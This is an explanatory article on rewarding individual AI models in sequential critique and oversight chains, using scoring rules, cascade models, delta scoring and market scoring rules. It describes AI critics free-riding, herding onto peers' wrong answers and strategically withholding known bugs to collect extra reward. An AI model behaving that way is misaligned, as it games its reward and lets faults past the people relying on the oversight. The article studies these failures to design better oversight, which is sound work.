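# Rewarding Individual Models in Sequential Critique and Oversight Chains

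## What is an oversight chain, and why is credit hard to divide?

An oversight chain is a sequence of AI models that take turns criticising and revising one judgment, each seeing what came before. The judgment might be whether code has a fault, whether a proof holds, or whether an answer is safe to act on. Developers build these chains because a single model's check misses things and people cannot closely read everything that models now produce. Training the models for this work requires a reward for each one, but the reward should reflect the quality of the final judgment, which the whole chain produces. Dividing the single reward for that judgment among the models is a problem of *credit assignment*. Statisticians and economists studied related problems long before language models existed, in the theory of scoring rules, prediction markets and cooperative games.

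### One chain, step by step

A chain starts from a claim that is either true or false, such as "this patch is faulty" (a patch is a proposed change to a program). The variable e is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The first judgment, p_0, is the probability that the claim is true, as judged before anyone has looked. Then the *critics*, who include debaters and reviewers, act in turn. The critic at turn t reads the material and all earlier turns, adds an objection, a rebuttal, a bare agreement or whatever else it has, and leaves a revised judgment p_t. After the last turn a *judge*, who may be a person or another model, uses the final judgment and the arguments behind it to reach a verdict, such as merging the patch or sending it back. Sometimes the truth comes out later, for example when a test fails or the program crashes for a customer, and one can then compare every p_t with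 e.

Take a patch that is faulty with prior probability 0.5, and three critics, A, B and C.

| Turn | What the critic brings | Odds of a fault | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing yet | 1 : 1 | p_0 = 0.5 |
| 1, critic A | a finding that is right 80% of the time | 4 : 1 | p_1 = 0.8 |
| 2, critic B | A's finding, restated | 4 : 1 | p_2 = 0.8 |
| 3, critic C | an independent finding, also right 80% of the time | 16 : 1 | p_3 = 16/17 ≈ 0.941 |

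The patch proves faulty, so e = 1. The numbers follow from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A's finding is four times as likely if the patch is faulty as if it is sound (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of a fault by four. C's finding multiplies them by four again, because it is independent of A's, conditional on whether the patch is faulty. B's turn is only a restatement, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A judge who mistook it for new evidence would reach odds of 64:1, or a probability of about 0.985, when the evidence supports only 0.941.

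### Chains on paper and in use

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a chain in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The researchers reasoned that a person may not notice a subtle flaw in an answer without help, so another system should point it out. The criticism may also have flaws that need pointing out, and so on.

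Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built such a chain in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A critique compares two responses, a critique of critiques gets the two responses plus two critiques, and each further level receives everything below it. With people in every role, accuracy on mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam rose from 66.29% for first responses to 82.50%, 90.62% and 93.75% at successive levels of critique. Part of that rise came from doing more work per question, since a majority vote among first responses reached 85.94% with the same total effort as the longest chain. At equal effort, the chain's advantage was therefore about 8 percentage points rather than 27. When Qwen2.5-72B, now an old model, critiqued its own answers to harder questions, accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.28% to 61.72% to 64.06%.

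Something like this already runs every day in code review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a service in which a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, verifies the candidates to filter out false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. A human still approves the change. After Anthropic adopted the service for its own code, the share of changes that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* documents a heavier version that independently reproduces and verifies each finding before reporting it. Strictly speaking, only the sequence of finding and then checking is a chain, since the finders work in parallel.

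Anthropic adds that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure reflects only false alarms, because engineers cannot mark a bug that every agent missed. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic trains these agents as a team or, if it does, how it divides rewards among them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) says that the public material on Claude Code covers how the product works but does not answer either question.

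### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose the truth does come out. How good was a judgment of 0.8? A *scoring rule* answers with a number S(p, e), the score for forecast p when outcome e occurs. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting what it actually believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, along with its best-known instance, the logarithmic rule. That rule pays the logarithm (natural, throughout) of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

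S(p, 1) = ln p and S(p, 0) = ln(1 − p).

Every score is zero or negative, and only complete certainty in the truth earns zero. Now take a critic that believes the claim with probability q and reports p. Its expected score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, negative when p is above q, and zero only at p = q, so the honest report is the single best one. With a belief of 0.7, honesty earns −0.611 on average. Inflating the report to 0.9 earns −0.765, and retreating to a non-committal 0.5 earns −0.693. The shortfall from any misreport is

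q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Many sensible-looking rules lack this property. For example, a rule could reward the critic with p if the claim is true and 1 − p if it is false, where p is the reported probability. A critic with a belief of 0.7 then does best by reporting certainty, which earns 0.7 on average, against 0.58 for reporting honestly. A rule that gives 1 whenever the side reported as likelier turns out to be right is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same reward. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning probability zero to something that then happens. That is one reason to train with the *Brier score*, −(e − p)², which is also strictly proper and never falls below −1.

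In *reinforcement learning*, a model's adjustable weights determine its *policy*, which is the probability it gives to each possible output for a given input. The training program samples outputs, computes a *reward* for each, and shifts the weights so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely. Over many rounds, this pushes the policy towards whatever raises expected reward, whether or not the designers intended it. A rule rewards critics for copying if copying raises their expected reward, and training under that rule will tend to produce copying.

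The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, or an admission of doubt from an error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added a Brier term that scores the model's stated confidence. On a question-answering dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed almost level (62.1%, against 63.0% with the usual reward).

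A proper scoring rule can still go wrong inside the training loop. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast real events and scored it once the events had resolved. The paper examined group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm that draws a group of outputs for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can distort training because the spread of the scores depends on which outcome occurred. Outcomes with widely spread scores then lose weight, and training favours a report that differs from the honest probability. Ye and colleagues therefore dropped the division.

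### One reward, several critics

The final judgment on the patch was good, but it is still unclear how to divide the credit for it. C plainly helped. B's contribution is harder to assess. Its turn changed nothing, but if B had gone first with the same finding, it would have moved the judgment to 0.8 and A's turn would have been redundant. The transcript also doesn't show whether B found the fault independently or took it from A's turn.

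That last difficulty is general. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, uses a small example to show that a transcript may not reveal whether an action helped. Suppose a critic's action always matches a hidden coin flip, and the observed reward is always 1. Depending on the unobserved rewards, taking the action could raise the reward by half a point on average or lower it by half a point, and the transcript would be the same in both cases. Rewinding to just before the critic's turn and continuing with a different action would distinguish them, but it requires running the rest of the chain many times.

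The simplest option is to leave credit undivided and use a *team reward*, which gives every critic the same amount based on the chain's final result. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied systems in which several agents write outputs but only one is used. There, a shared reward moves training in the right direction on average, but random variation in the other agents' outputs adds noise to each agent's update. In their runs with nine agents, agents learned faster from a signal based on their own contributions. Longer chains probably make the problem worse because, as Zhang argues in the survey of multi-agent training, the effect of any single decision is harder to identify when more decisions share one reward.

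### Free-riding, herding and withholding

Noise slows training down. A credit rule can also teach the wrong behaviour, and three failures matter most for oversight.

*Free-riding* is collecting reward without doing the work of checking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found something very like it in a system where one agent plans, a second carries out the reasoning, and both receive the same final reward. As training went on, the second agent often just summarised or copied the first, or wrote nothing at all. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems slipped from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. The shared reward was not the only culprit. A term in the training formula that divides by the number of turns also favoured short exchanges, and lazy exchanges are short; removing the term eased the problem without curing it. (The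 two agents were also one set of weights under two prompts, so this was hardly one model exploiting another.)

*Herding* is following earlier verdicts instead of using one's own evidence. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested for it with unfamiliar songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Agents took turns picking four of 48 titles, reading the lyrics and recommending or rejecting each song. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, all 13 models drifted away from the choices they made in isolation. For 12 of the 13, the first 30 agents' picks predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents working alone did. The drift was about nine times as large as in a comparable experiment with people, though the people chose among different songs and the comparison is rough. More capable models herded less.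 These agents were not rewarded for agreeing, so a credit rule that rewards agreement would add to an existing tendency.

In chains that look more like oversight, early errors may shrink as they pass along. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three agents judged the same official evidence in turn, and the second and third also received the previous agent's stance and reason. Slanted comments that only the first agent saw shifted its judgment by 0.171. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, so access to the evidence undid a bit more than half of it. In the song experiment, by contrast, the counts influenced which lyrics an agent read, and there was no right answer to correct its judgment against.

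*Strategic withholding* is keeping back a known objection because revealing it later, in parts, or never earns more reward. For example, a reviewer might find two bugs in a patch under a rule that gives a fixed reward for each turn with a valid objection. The reviewer earns twice as much by reporting the bugs in separate turns as by reporting both at once, but if the judge closes the review before the second report, the patch ships with the unreported bug.

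A related failure can occur without any strategy. He, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* that groups of people and groups of language models tend to discuss what every member knows and overlook facts that only one member holds. An objection that one critic holds and doesn't share is such a fact. In the paper's experiments, groups that did share such facts were right more often than a set of solo agents with the same total budget, even when the set was counted as right if any one of its agents was.

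Three families of credit rule are meant to improve on equal shares. *Accuracy-based credit* rewards a critic for how correct its own verdict is, regardless of the judgment it received. *Delta scoring* gives a critic the score of the judgment it leaves minus the score of the judgment it received. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, gives each critic its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the group could have been assembled.

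## Does paying every critic for a correct verdict lead to copying?

A developer can apply a scoring rule to each critic's own verdict, or use a team reward and give it to every critic whole or in equal shares. For the faulty patch above, the logarithmic rule gives these amounts:

| Critic | Own verdict | Team reward, given whole | Team reward, split three ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first finding | −0.223 | −0.061 | −0.020 |
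| B, restates A | −0.223 | −0.061 | −0.020 |
| C, second finding | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.020 |

Under own-verdict pay, B earns the same for repeating the finding as A does for making it. C's finding was no better than A's, but C earns the most (−0.061) because it came later and could add its evidence to what A had left. A fourth critic that restated C's judgment would have earned the same as C, well ahead of A.

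Whether B learns to copy A in training depends on how much more reward B would get by checking, not on the apparent unfairness of rewarding them equally. Suppose any critic who checks the patch gets an independent finding that is right 80% of the time. A's check raises its expected score from −0.693 to −0.500, a gain of 0.193. B can expect −0.500 by repeating A's verdict, and a check of its own would add 0.126. If B checks and agrees with A, a third critic would gain only 0.045 by checking too.

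So under a strictly proper rule, checking still raises a critic's expected reward, but by less as the judgment becomes surer. Now suppose each check reduces the critic's reward by 0.05, perhaps through a penalty on the text a model generates. The first two critics then check, and the third restates the earlier judgment. Restating can be reasonable, since an obvious bug doesn't need a hundred reviews. But each critic is rewarded only for its own verdict, so it gets nothing for the help its findings give to later critics.

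A reward of 1 for a correct yes/no verdict and 0 for a wrong one is much worse. B is right 80% of the time if it copies A. If B checks and agrees with A, its verdict stays the same. If it disagrees, the two findings cancel out and B has a 50% chance of being right. Its overall accuracy is 80% whether it checks or copies, so checking doesn't raise its expected reward. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if checking takes any effort, only the first agent checks and every later agent imitates.

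### Free-riding on a shared reward

The classic account of free-riding in teams is by Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. As Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets the problem out, each member i chooses an effort a_i that the others can't observe, and the team gets an output x that depends on everybody's effort. Member i receives a share s_i(x). It will work harder until

s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂a_i = the cost of a little more effort,

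where s_i′(x) is the part of each extra unit of output that goes to i. The team as a whole does best when ∂x/∂a_i itself equals that cost, which requires s_i′(x) = 1 for every member. But if the members divide the output among themselves and nothing else, their parts of an extra unit must add up to 1. With N equal shares each member gets 1/N of what its effort produces and bears all of the cost.

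In the patch example, suppose A and C both check. The final judgment then scores −0.374 on average, and a check by B would raise this to −0.282, a gain of 0.092. If the penalty for checking is 0.05, the gain is larger, so B should check. B does best by checking if it receives the whole team reward. If the reward is split three ways, however, B's share of the gain is 0.031, which is less than the penalty, so it does best by skipping the check.

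Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who administers a scheme in which payments needn't add up to the output. Firms find this expensive. When a good result needs everyone's effort, each member's contribution is worth the entire output, and, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, there isn't enough output to pay each of them that much. A training reward is only a number, though, so a developer can avoid this problem at no cost by giving every critic the full reward, such as −0.061, instead of splitting it. The budget limit applies again if the critics belong to different companies that want money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the remedy can fail when members dislike risk, but this matters little for a training algorithm that maximises average reward.

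Splitting the score evenly is harmless if the reward contains nothing else, because dividing every score by three doesn't change which output scores higher. The split matters when the reward includes another term, such as a penalty for length or for drifting too far from the original model, because it shrinks the score relative to that term.

Giving each model the whole team reward still adds noise to training. In the patch example, the final score varies between patches with a standard deviation of about 0.57, while B's check adds 0.092 on average. Measuring that difference at two standard errors from zero would take a little over 300 runs in which B checks and as many in which it doesn't. B still has an incentive to check, but detecting it in training takes a lot of data. Shared rewards remain common. Of the 51 works in Zhang's survey with a classified reward design, 10 use a shared reward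 and 15 use a hybrid.

The closest case in training is the lazy agents that Zhang and colleagues found. They measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's turn and recording how much the probabilities for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had influence. During training, the influence of the agent that was supposed to do the reasoning rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The trained pair averaged 51.97% across seven mathematics benchmarks, lower than the 55.08% averaged by the same 7-billion-parameter model trained alone.

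That system did not explicitly penalize effort, so on a strict reading of Holmstrom no model had a reason to shirk. But the term that favoured exchanges with fewer turns penalized effort by accident. Instructing the models not to give trivial replies added 1.2 percentage points on one benchmark. The researchers improved results more, to an average of 58.43%, by removing the term and adding two rewards, one for turns that influenced what followed and one for well-judged restarts. Dropping either the corrected formula or the credit for influence made the repaired system clearly worse.

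### Herding among perfectly rational critics

Herding, unlike free-riding, can happen even when checking takes no effort and every critic reasons perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of this in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called the result an *information cascade*, a situation in which a person's best action no longer depends on their own evidence.

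In this version of the patch example, the patch is initially equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each critic gets a private finding that is right 80% of the time, announces only "faulty" or "sound", and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct. The first critic announces what its finding indicates. The second does the same if its finding agrees with the first verdict. If they disagree, the two findings cancel out, so the second critic picks a verdict at random.

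Suppose the first two critics both say "faulty". The probability of this is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 if the patch is faulty and 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 if it is sound, so the two verdicts put the odds of a fault at 6:1. If the third critic's own finding indicates that the patch is sound, the odds are divided by four, to 1.5:1, which still favours a fault. The third critic therefore says "faulty" whatever it finds. The fourth critic learns nothing from that verdict and faces the same 6:1 odds, as does every later critic.

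With these numbers a cascade starts at the third critic 84% of the time. For findings of accuracy p, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the probability that the eventual cascade is correct as

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which is 0.857 for p = 0.8. Three critics who voted without seeing one another would be right 89.6% of the time, and nine would be right 98.0% of the time. An endless chain of rational critics does worse than three blind ones. (A little stubbornness helps: if critics in a tie always went with their own finding instead of tossing a coin, the chain's figure would rise to 94.1%.)

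Putting the best critic first can make copying even worse. If the second critic has information showing that the first is even slightly more accurate, it defers to the first, and the whole chain depends on one finding. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, which limits this kind of deference.

### Why probabilities carry more than verdicts

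The cascade depends on critics announcing only "faulty" or "sound". If they instead report probabilities and are scored by a strictly proper rule, later critics can recover the third critic's contrary finding. The first two findings put the odds of a fault at 16:1, because the second critic's report now shows what it found, without a coin toss obscuring it. The third critic divides these odds by four and reports 0.8. With a supporting finding it would have reported 64/65, or about 0.985. The fourth critic can infer the third's finding by dividing the odds after its turn by the odds before it. Here that is 4:1 divided by 16:1, or a factor of one quarter, which corresponds to one finding against a fault. Honest reporting maximises the third critic's own expected score, so it doesn't need to be told to consider later critics.

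Bikhchandani and colleagues examine a version in which each agent's penalty is the squared distance between its report and the truth, which is the Brier score. The long-run error goes to zero as the number of permitted reports grows, but the scale has to be fine enough. If findings are right 70% of the time and only three reports are permitted (0, 0.5 and 1), the first critic does best by reporting 0.5 whatever it finds, and so does every later critic. Allowing five reports cuts the typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2. If findings are right only 51% of the time, even 49 permitted reports are no better than three. A chain whose critics answer "low", "medium" or "high" could therefore lose a lot of evidence.

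Letting agents answer on a fine scale doesn't prevent copying if near misses earn nothing. In Banerjee's model, agents may choose any number between 0 and 1, but only an exact match with the truth earns a reward. An earlier agent's number might be exactly right, but a compromise between it and a later agent's own number is almost certainly wrong, so the later agent copies the earlier number. Grading a chain's mathematics answers by exact match creates much the same incentive.

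Reading evidence out of probabilities also requires critics to know how reliable their predecessors are and which evidence is new, and they may know neither. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models chose 50 times which of two peers to give an arithmetic problem. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. All three models tested, including GPT-5, tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the less accurate one. Critics may also count the same evidence more than once. In economic models where agents treat all earlier verdicts as independent, the agents grow increasingly confident in what the first few said, even when it is false. A rational cascade is easier to break, because everyone knows how little evidence supports it, and one public test result may be enough.

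### Habit or reward?

Language models often copy their peers even without a credit rule. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and asked them again after three scripted peers had asserted the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the peers' answer on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. A single peer rarely changed a model's answer.

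The questions needed an unstated intermediate step, such as Spain in "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is". Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activations into words to look for that step after a model had switched to the wrong answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the step appeared among the top hundred decoded tokens 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The difference was 22 to 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama. These models still carried information that pointed away from the verdict they gave, although representing a step isn't the same as believing it. This closely resembles the case of the third critic in a cascade, whose finding never reaches the fourth.

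Conformity was lower in other tests. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models facing seven unanimous wrong peers adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when told to reason first. The rate rose to 16.4% when the model and its peers were assigned to the same arbitrary colour group, and fell to 4.2% when the peers were assigned to a different group from the model. In the classic experiments with people, one ally who gives the right answer sharply reduces conformity. In this study, an ally from the majority's group made no difference, and one from the opposite group increased conformity when the majority shared the model's group. A lone dissenting critic may therefore do less to reduce conformity among later critics than the human evidence suggests.

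Some apparent conformity is just instability, since models sometimes change their answers without seeing anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, answer exam questions independently. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under separate conditions. In the condition with no information about peers, 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in that condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw its peers' answers. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

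Models may also recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) replaced a bare count of peers' choices with a round-table discussion, and a previously reported herd effect shrank substantially and in some configurations disappeared. That weakens the case for treating laboratory rates as rates in real chains. It doesn't remove the effect from Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, where the counts came from the agents' own earlier choices. In the comparable human experiment, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no such reliable correction, and the average change was close to zero when the list put popular songs first.

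None of these conformity tests rewarded the agents for accuracy or agreement, and none updated their weights. The models therefore already tended to copy, although earlier training may well have taught them to. By contrast, both agents in the planner-and-reasoner system contributed before training, and one became lazy and stopped contributing during it. The evidence so far suggests that a developer's own reward can cause free-riding, but that herding is mostly already present in the models the developer starts with.

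Rewarding accuracy would weaken a critic's inherited habit of following others' verdicts when those verdicts are wrong and strengthen it when they are right. Peers in the conformity tests are usually wrong by design, but predecessors in a working chain are, we hope, mostly right. A critic with no evidence of its own expects a score of −0.500 from repeating a predecessor who is right 80% of the time, and −0.693 from admitting ignorance with a report of 0.5. Training critics on the accuracy of their own verdicts will therefore tend to teach them to copy predecessors more when those predecessors are more reliable, which will leave them least watchful for the mistakes of a normally reliable predecessor.

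Suppressing agreement does not by itself solve the problem of copying. In a study by Hao and colleagues, when at least one peer had the right answer, peers were about 9 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong agent than to mislead a correct one, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's original answer. Discouraging agents from adopting peers' answers reduced both kinds of switch and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

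### Independent first verdicts

In 1992, both groups of economists identified the same remedy, which was to keep some early agents from seeing the others' choices. In an oversight chain, each critic would commit to a probability before reading anyone else's and be scored on that probability. In the patch example, A and C each have one finding, report 0.8 and score −0.223. B also scores −0.223 if it has found the fault independently, but without a finding of its own it can do no better than report 0.5, which scores −0.693. Rewarding each critic for its own verdict now separates a copyist from a critic that did the work, which it couldn't do when B spoke second.

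Hiding critics' verdicts from one another does not make their findings independent. In a test by Hao and colleagues, five copies of GPT-4o all agreed on nearly four-fifths of 4,900 questions before any of them had seen another's answer. A majority vote among the five was 76.22% accurate, against 75.13% for a single copy, and took five times the compute. The vote's accuracy rose to 77.35% whether the copies reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, though the second method produced 57% more text. *Minority Sentinel*, a 2026 paper on when to overrule a majority, cites earlier work that found no significant difference between debate and independent answering once the method of combining answers is the same. Blind verdicts protect whatever diversity the critics have, but to get more, a developer would have to vary the models, the tools or the parts of the code they examine.

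When Ni and Zou repeated their test with the model's earlier answer hidden from it, the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in rose from 8% to 89%. For that model at least, committing to an answer helped it resist only while it could still see the answer. But a visible answer can also preserve errors. In the planner-and-reasoner system, letting the reasoning agent discard its earlier output and start again raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Keeping the critic's first probability on record for scoring, while letting it argue for a different verdict later, seems a reasonable compromise, though neither experiment tested this.

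A blind round also defeats much of the purpose of a chain. Critics can't rebut a false alarm they haven't read. Two critics who find the same bug also both receive the full reward, even though the judge learns nothing more about the patch from the second report if both are based on the same line of code.

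## What changes when a critic is paid only for improving the judgment?

One way to avoid paying twice for the same bug is delta scoring, which pays the critic at turn t only for the change it makes to the score:

S(p_t, e) − S(p_{t−1}, e).

This needs the truth, e, to come out eventually (substituting a judge's belief for it brings problems of its own). With the logarithmic rule, the patch example gives these rewards:

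| Critic | Judgment before and after | Reward if the patch is faulty | Reward if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first finding | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| B, restates A | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, second finding | 0.8 → 0.941 | 0.163 | −1.224 |
| Whole chain | 0.5 → 0.941 | 0.633 | −2.140 |

The patch was faulty, so critics A, B and C earn 0.470, 0 and 0.163. B got as much as A under accuracy-based credit and now gets nothing. A earns almost three times as much as C for a finding of the same quality, because the judgment was already fairly good when C arrived. Accuracy-based credit had the opposite bias and gave C the most.

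### A shared scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson devised this rule for prediction markets. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) starts from two older tools with opposite weaknesses. A scoring rule can get an honest probability out of one person, but it doesn't produce a single estimate when several people disagree. A betting market does, but only if people are willing to bet against each other. If one person knows something and the others know that they don't, nobody will bet against that person and the market reveals nothing. Hanson's *market scoring rule* keeps one public probability that anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it collects the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. An oversight chain adds written arguments to these probabilities.

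The payments are cheap to fund because each critic's first term is the next critic's subtracted term. Everything in the middle cancels, and the total for T turns is

S(p_T, e) − S(p_0, e).

For the patch, the total payment is ln 0.941 − ln 0.5 = 0.633, as in the table. The total depends on the starting and final judgments, not on how many critics took part. With the logarithmic rule and a starting judgment of 0.5, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Suppose a developer instead pays each critic for accuracy and adds ln 2 to every score, so that an uninformative report of 0.5 earns zero. The developer then pays A, B and C a total of 1.573, plus another 0.633 for every further critic who restates C's judgment.

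A developer who already has an opinion should use it as the chain's starting judgment. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that this minimises the critics' expected total reward, which is then at most the entropy of the starting belief (a measure of its uncertainty). If 1% of patches are faulty and the chain starts at 0.01, the critics receive at most 0.056 per patch on average. They receive ln 100, or about 4.6, for establishing a single fault with certainty, so most of the reward goes to the rare patches where they overturn the starting judgment.

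The judgment doesn't have to be a probability. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, applied the same idea to machine-learning contests. They were unhappy with the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting how people would rate films. An improvement of 9.9% earned nothing, one of 20% earned no more than one of 10%, and competing teams had good reason to keep their methods private. In Abernethy and Frongillo's contest, the organiser posts a current model w and participants take turns replacing it. Once hidden test data X come out, a participant who replaced w with w′ earns

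L(w; X) − L(w′; X),

where L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. The sum telescopes as before, and the organiser can scale L to fit a fixed budget. A chain that rewrites the patch itself could use the number of failed hidden tests as L. A critic whose revision cut the failures from five to two would earn 3, and one whose revision raised them from two to four would pay 2.

### Why losses have to count

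Suppose a fourth critic, D, wrongly disputes the findings and lowers the judgment on the faulty patch from 0.941 back to 0.5. D loses 0.633. If a fifth critic, E, refutes D and restores the judgment, E earns the 0.633 that D lost. When real money is involved, Hanson has each participant deposit enough to cover its worst loss, which for A's move would be 0.916. In training, the program can assign a negative reward instead.

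If a developer rewarded improvements and ignored damage, B could earn 0.179 on average by claiming to be certain of a fault, even with nothing to go on but A's finding. Claiming to be certain that the patch is *sound* would earn even more, 0.322 on average, because B would be right less often but gain much more each time. Honestly restating A's 0.8 would earn nothing. D and E could also repeat their routine indefinitely, with D doing damage without penalty and E earning 0.633 for each repair.

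Reinforcement learning has a well-known version of this problem. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm taught a learning program to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The program learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state of the task. Adding

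γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which policy is best, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. Any other addition can change it, unless more is known about the task. A loop now earns nothing (take γ = 1), since the learner pays back on the way out whatever it collected on the way in.

Delta scoring is a form of potential-based reward shaping, with the score of the current judgment as the potential and γ = 1. If one model played every turn and maximised its total reward, it would get the final score minus a constant, so its best policy would be the same as under a team reward. The theorem doesn't carry over to separate critics that each receive only their own reward, because each critic maximises the score at its own turn and gets no reward for what happens later. Ng, Harada and Russell also found that a well-chosen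 potential can shorten learning substantially, which may be the more useful result for oversight chains.

### Does it stop free-riding?

B's reward for restating A has fallen to zero, which looks like a cure. But if B has only one turn, the score of the judgment it finds is settled before it acts. Subtracting that score changes the reward for each of B's options by the same amount:

| What B does after A leaves 0.8 | Expected accuracy reward | Expected delta reward |
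|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.5, ignoring A | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| Counts A's finding twice, reports 0.941 | −0.615 | −0.115 |
| Repeats 0.8 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Checks, then reports honestly | −0.374 | 0.126 |

The two columns differ by 0.500 in every row. Checking beats repeating by 0.126 under both rules, so delta scoring doesn't change which critics find a check worth its cost. The pull towards deferring to A is also unchanged, since repeating A beats ignoring it by 0.193 either way. Hanson made the corresponding point about honesty: a participant can't alter the previous report, so it reports truthfully whenever it would do so under the ordinary scoring rule. (A critic with several turns can influence the judgment it will find later, and that opens the door to withholding.)

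Delta scoring also has any defect present in the underlying score. When that score depends only on whether a yes/no verdict is right or wrong, B still gains nothing by checking, and the cascade happens as before.

The rule makes it easy to see what a critic's evidence is worth. For the logarithmic rule, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, give the expected profit of an honest one-turn trader as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new probability and the old one. If B's check contradicts A, the judgment moves from 0.8 to 0.5 and B can expect 0.223. If the check agrees with A, the judgment moves to 0.941 and B can expect 0.081. Well-founded dissent is worth nearly three times as much as well-founded agreement. The difference between the two amounts was the same under accuracy-based credit, but a large payment for agreeing with A hid it.

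### What a zero for doing nothing is good for

Rewarding critics for doing nothing matters most when they can choose whether to take part. Under the accuracy scheme with ln 2 added, a critic that only repeats A earns 0.193 on average, so outside vendors would have a strong incentive to fill the chain with such critics. Under delta scoring, a critic that repeats A earns nothing, so even a tiny running cost would make taking part unprofitable. Hanson expects markets to sort people in this way, with traders choosing the topics they know best and losing money if they overrate themselves. A developer doesn't get this benefit if it orders a model to take a turn.

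It also matters when a developer uses past rewards to decide which critics to keep or trust. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a small example of this.

In that experiment, ten language-model agents took turns trading under Hanson's logarithmic rule. Each began with $100 and kept its winnings across 50 questions. Bets grew with wealth, so agents with good records gained more influence over the price. But the agents also tended to fail together on hard questions, and moving money between agents that make the same mistake doesn't correct it. An honest check also earns more at the first turn than at the second, so a fair ranking has to compare critics at the same turn or, as in this experiment, shuffle the order.

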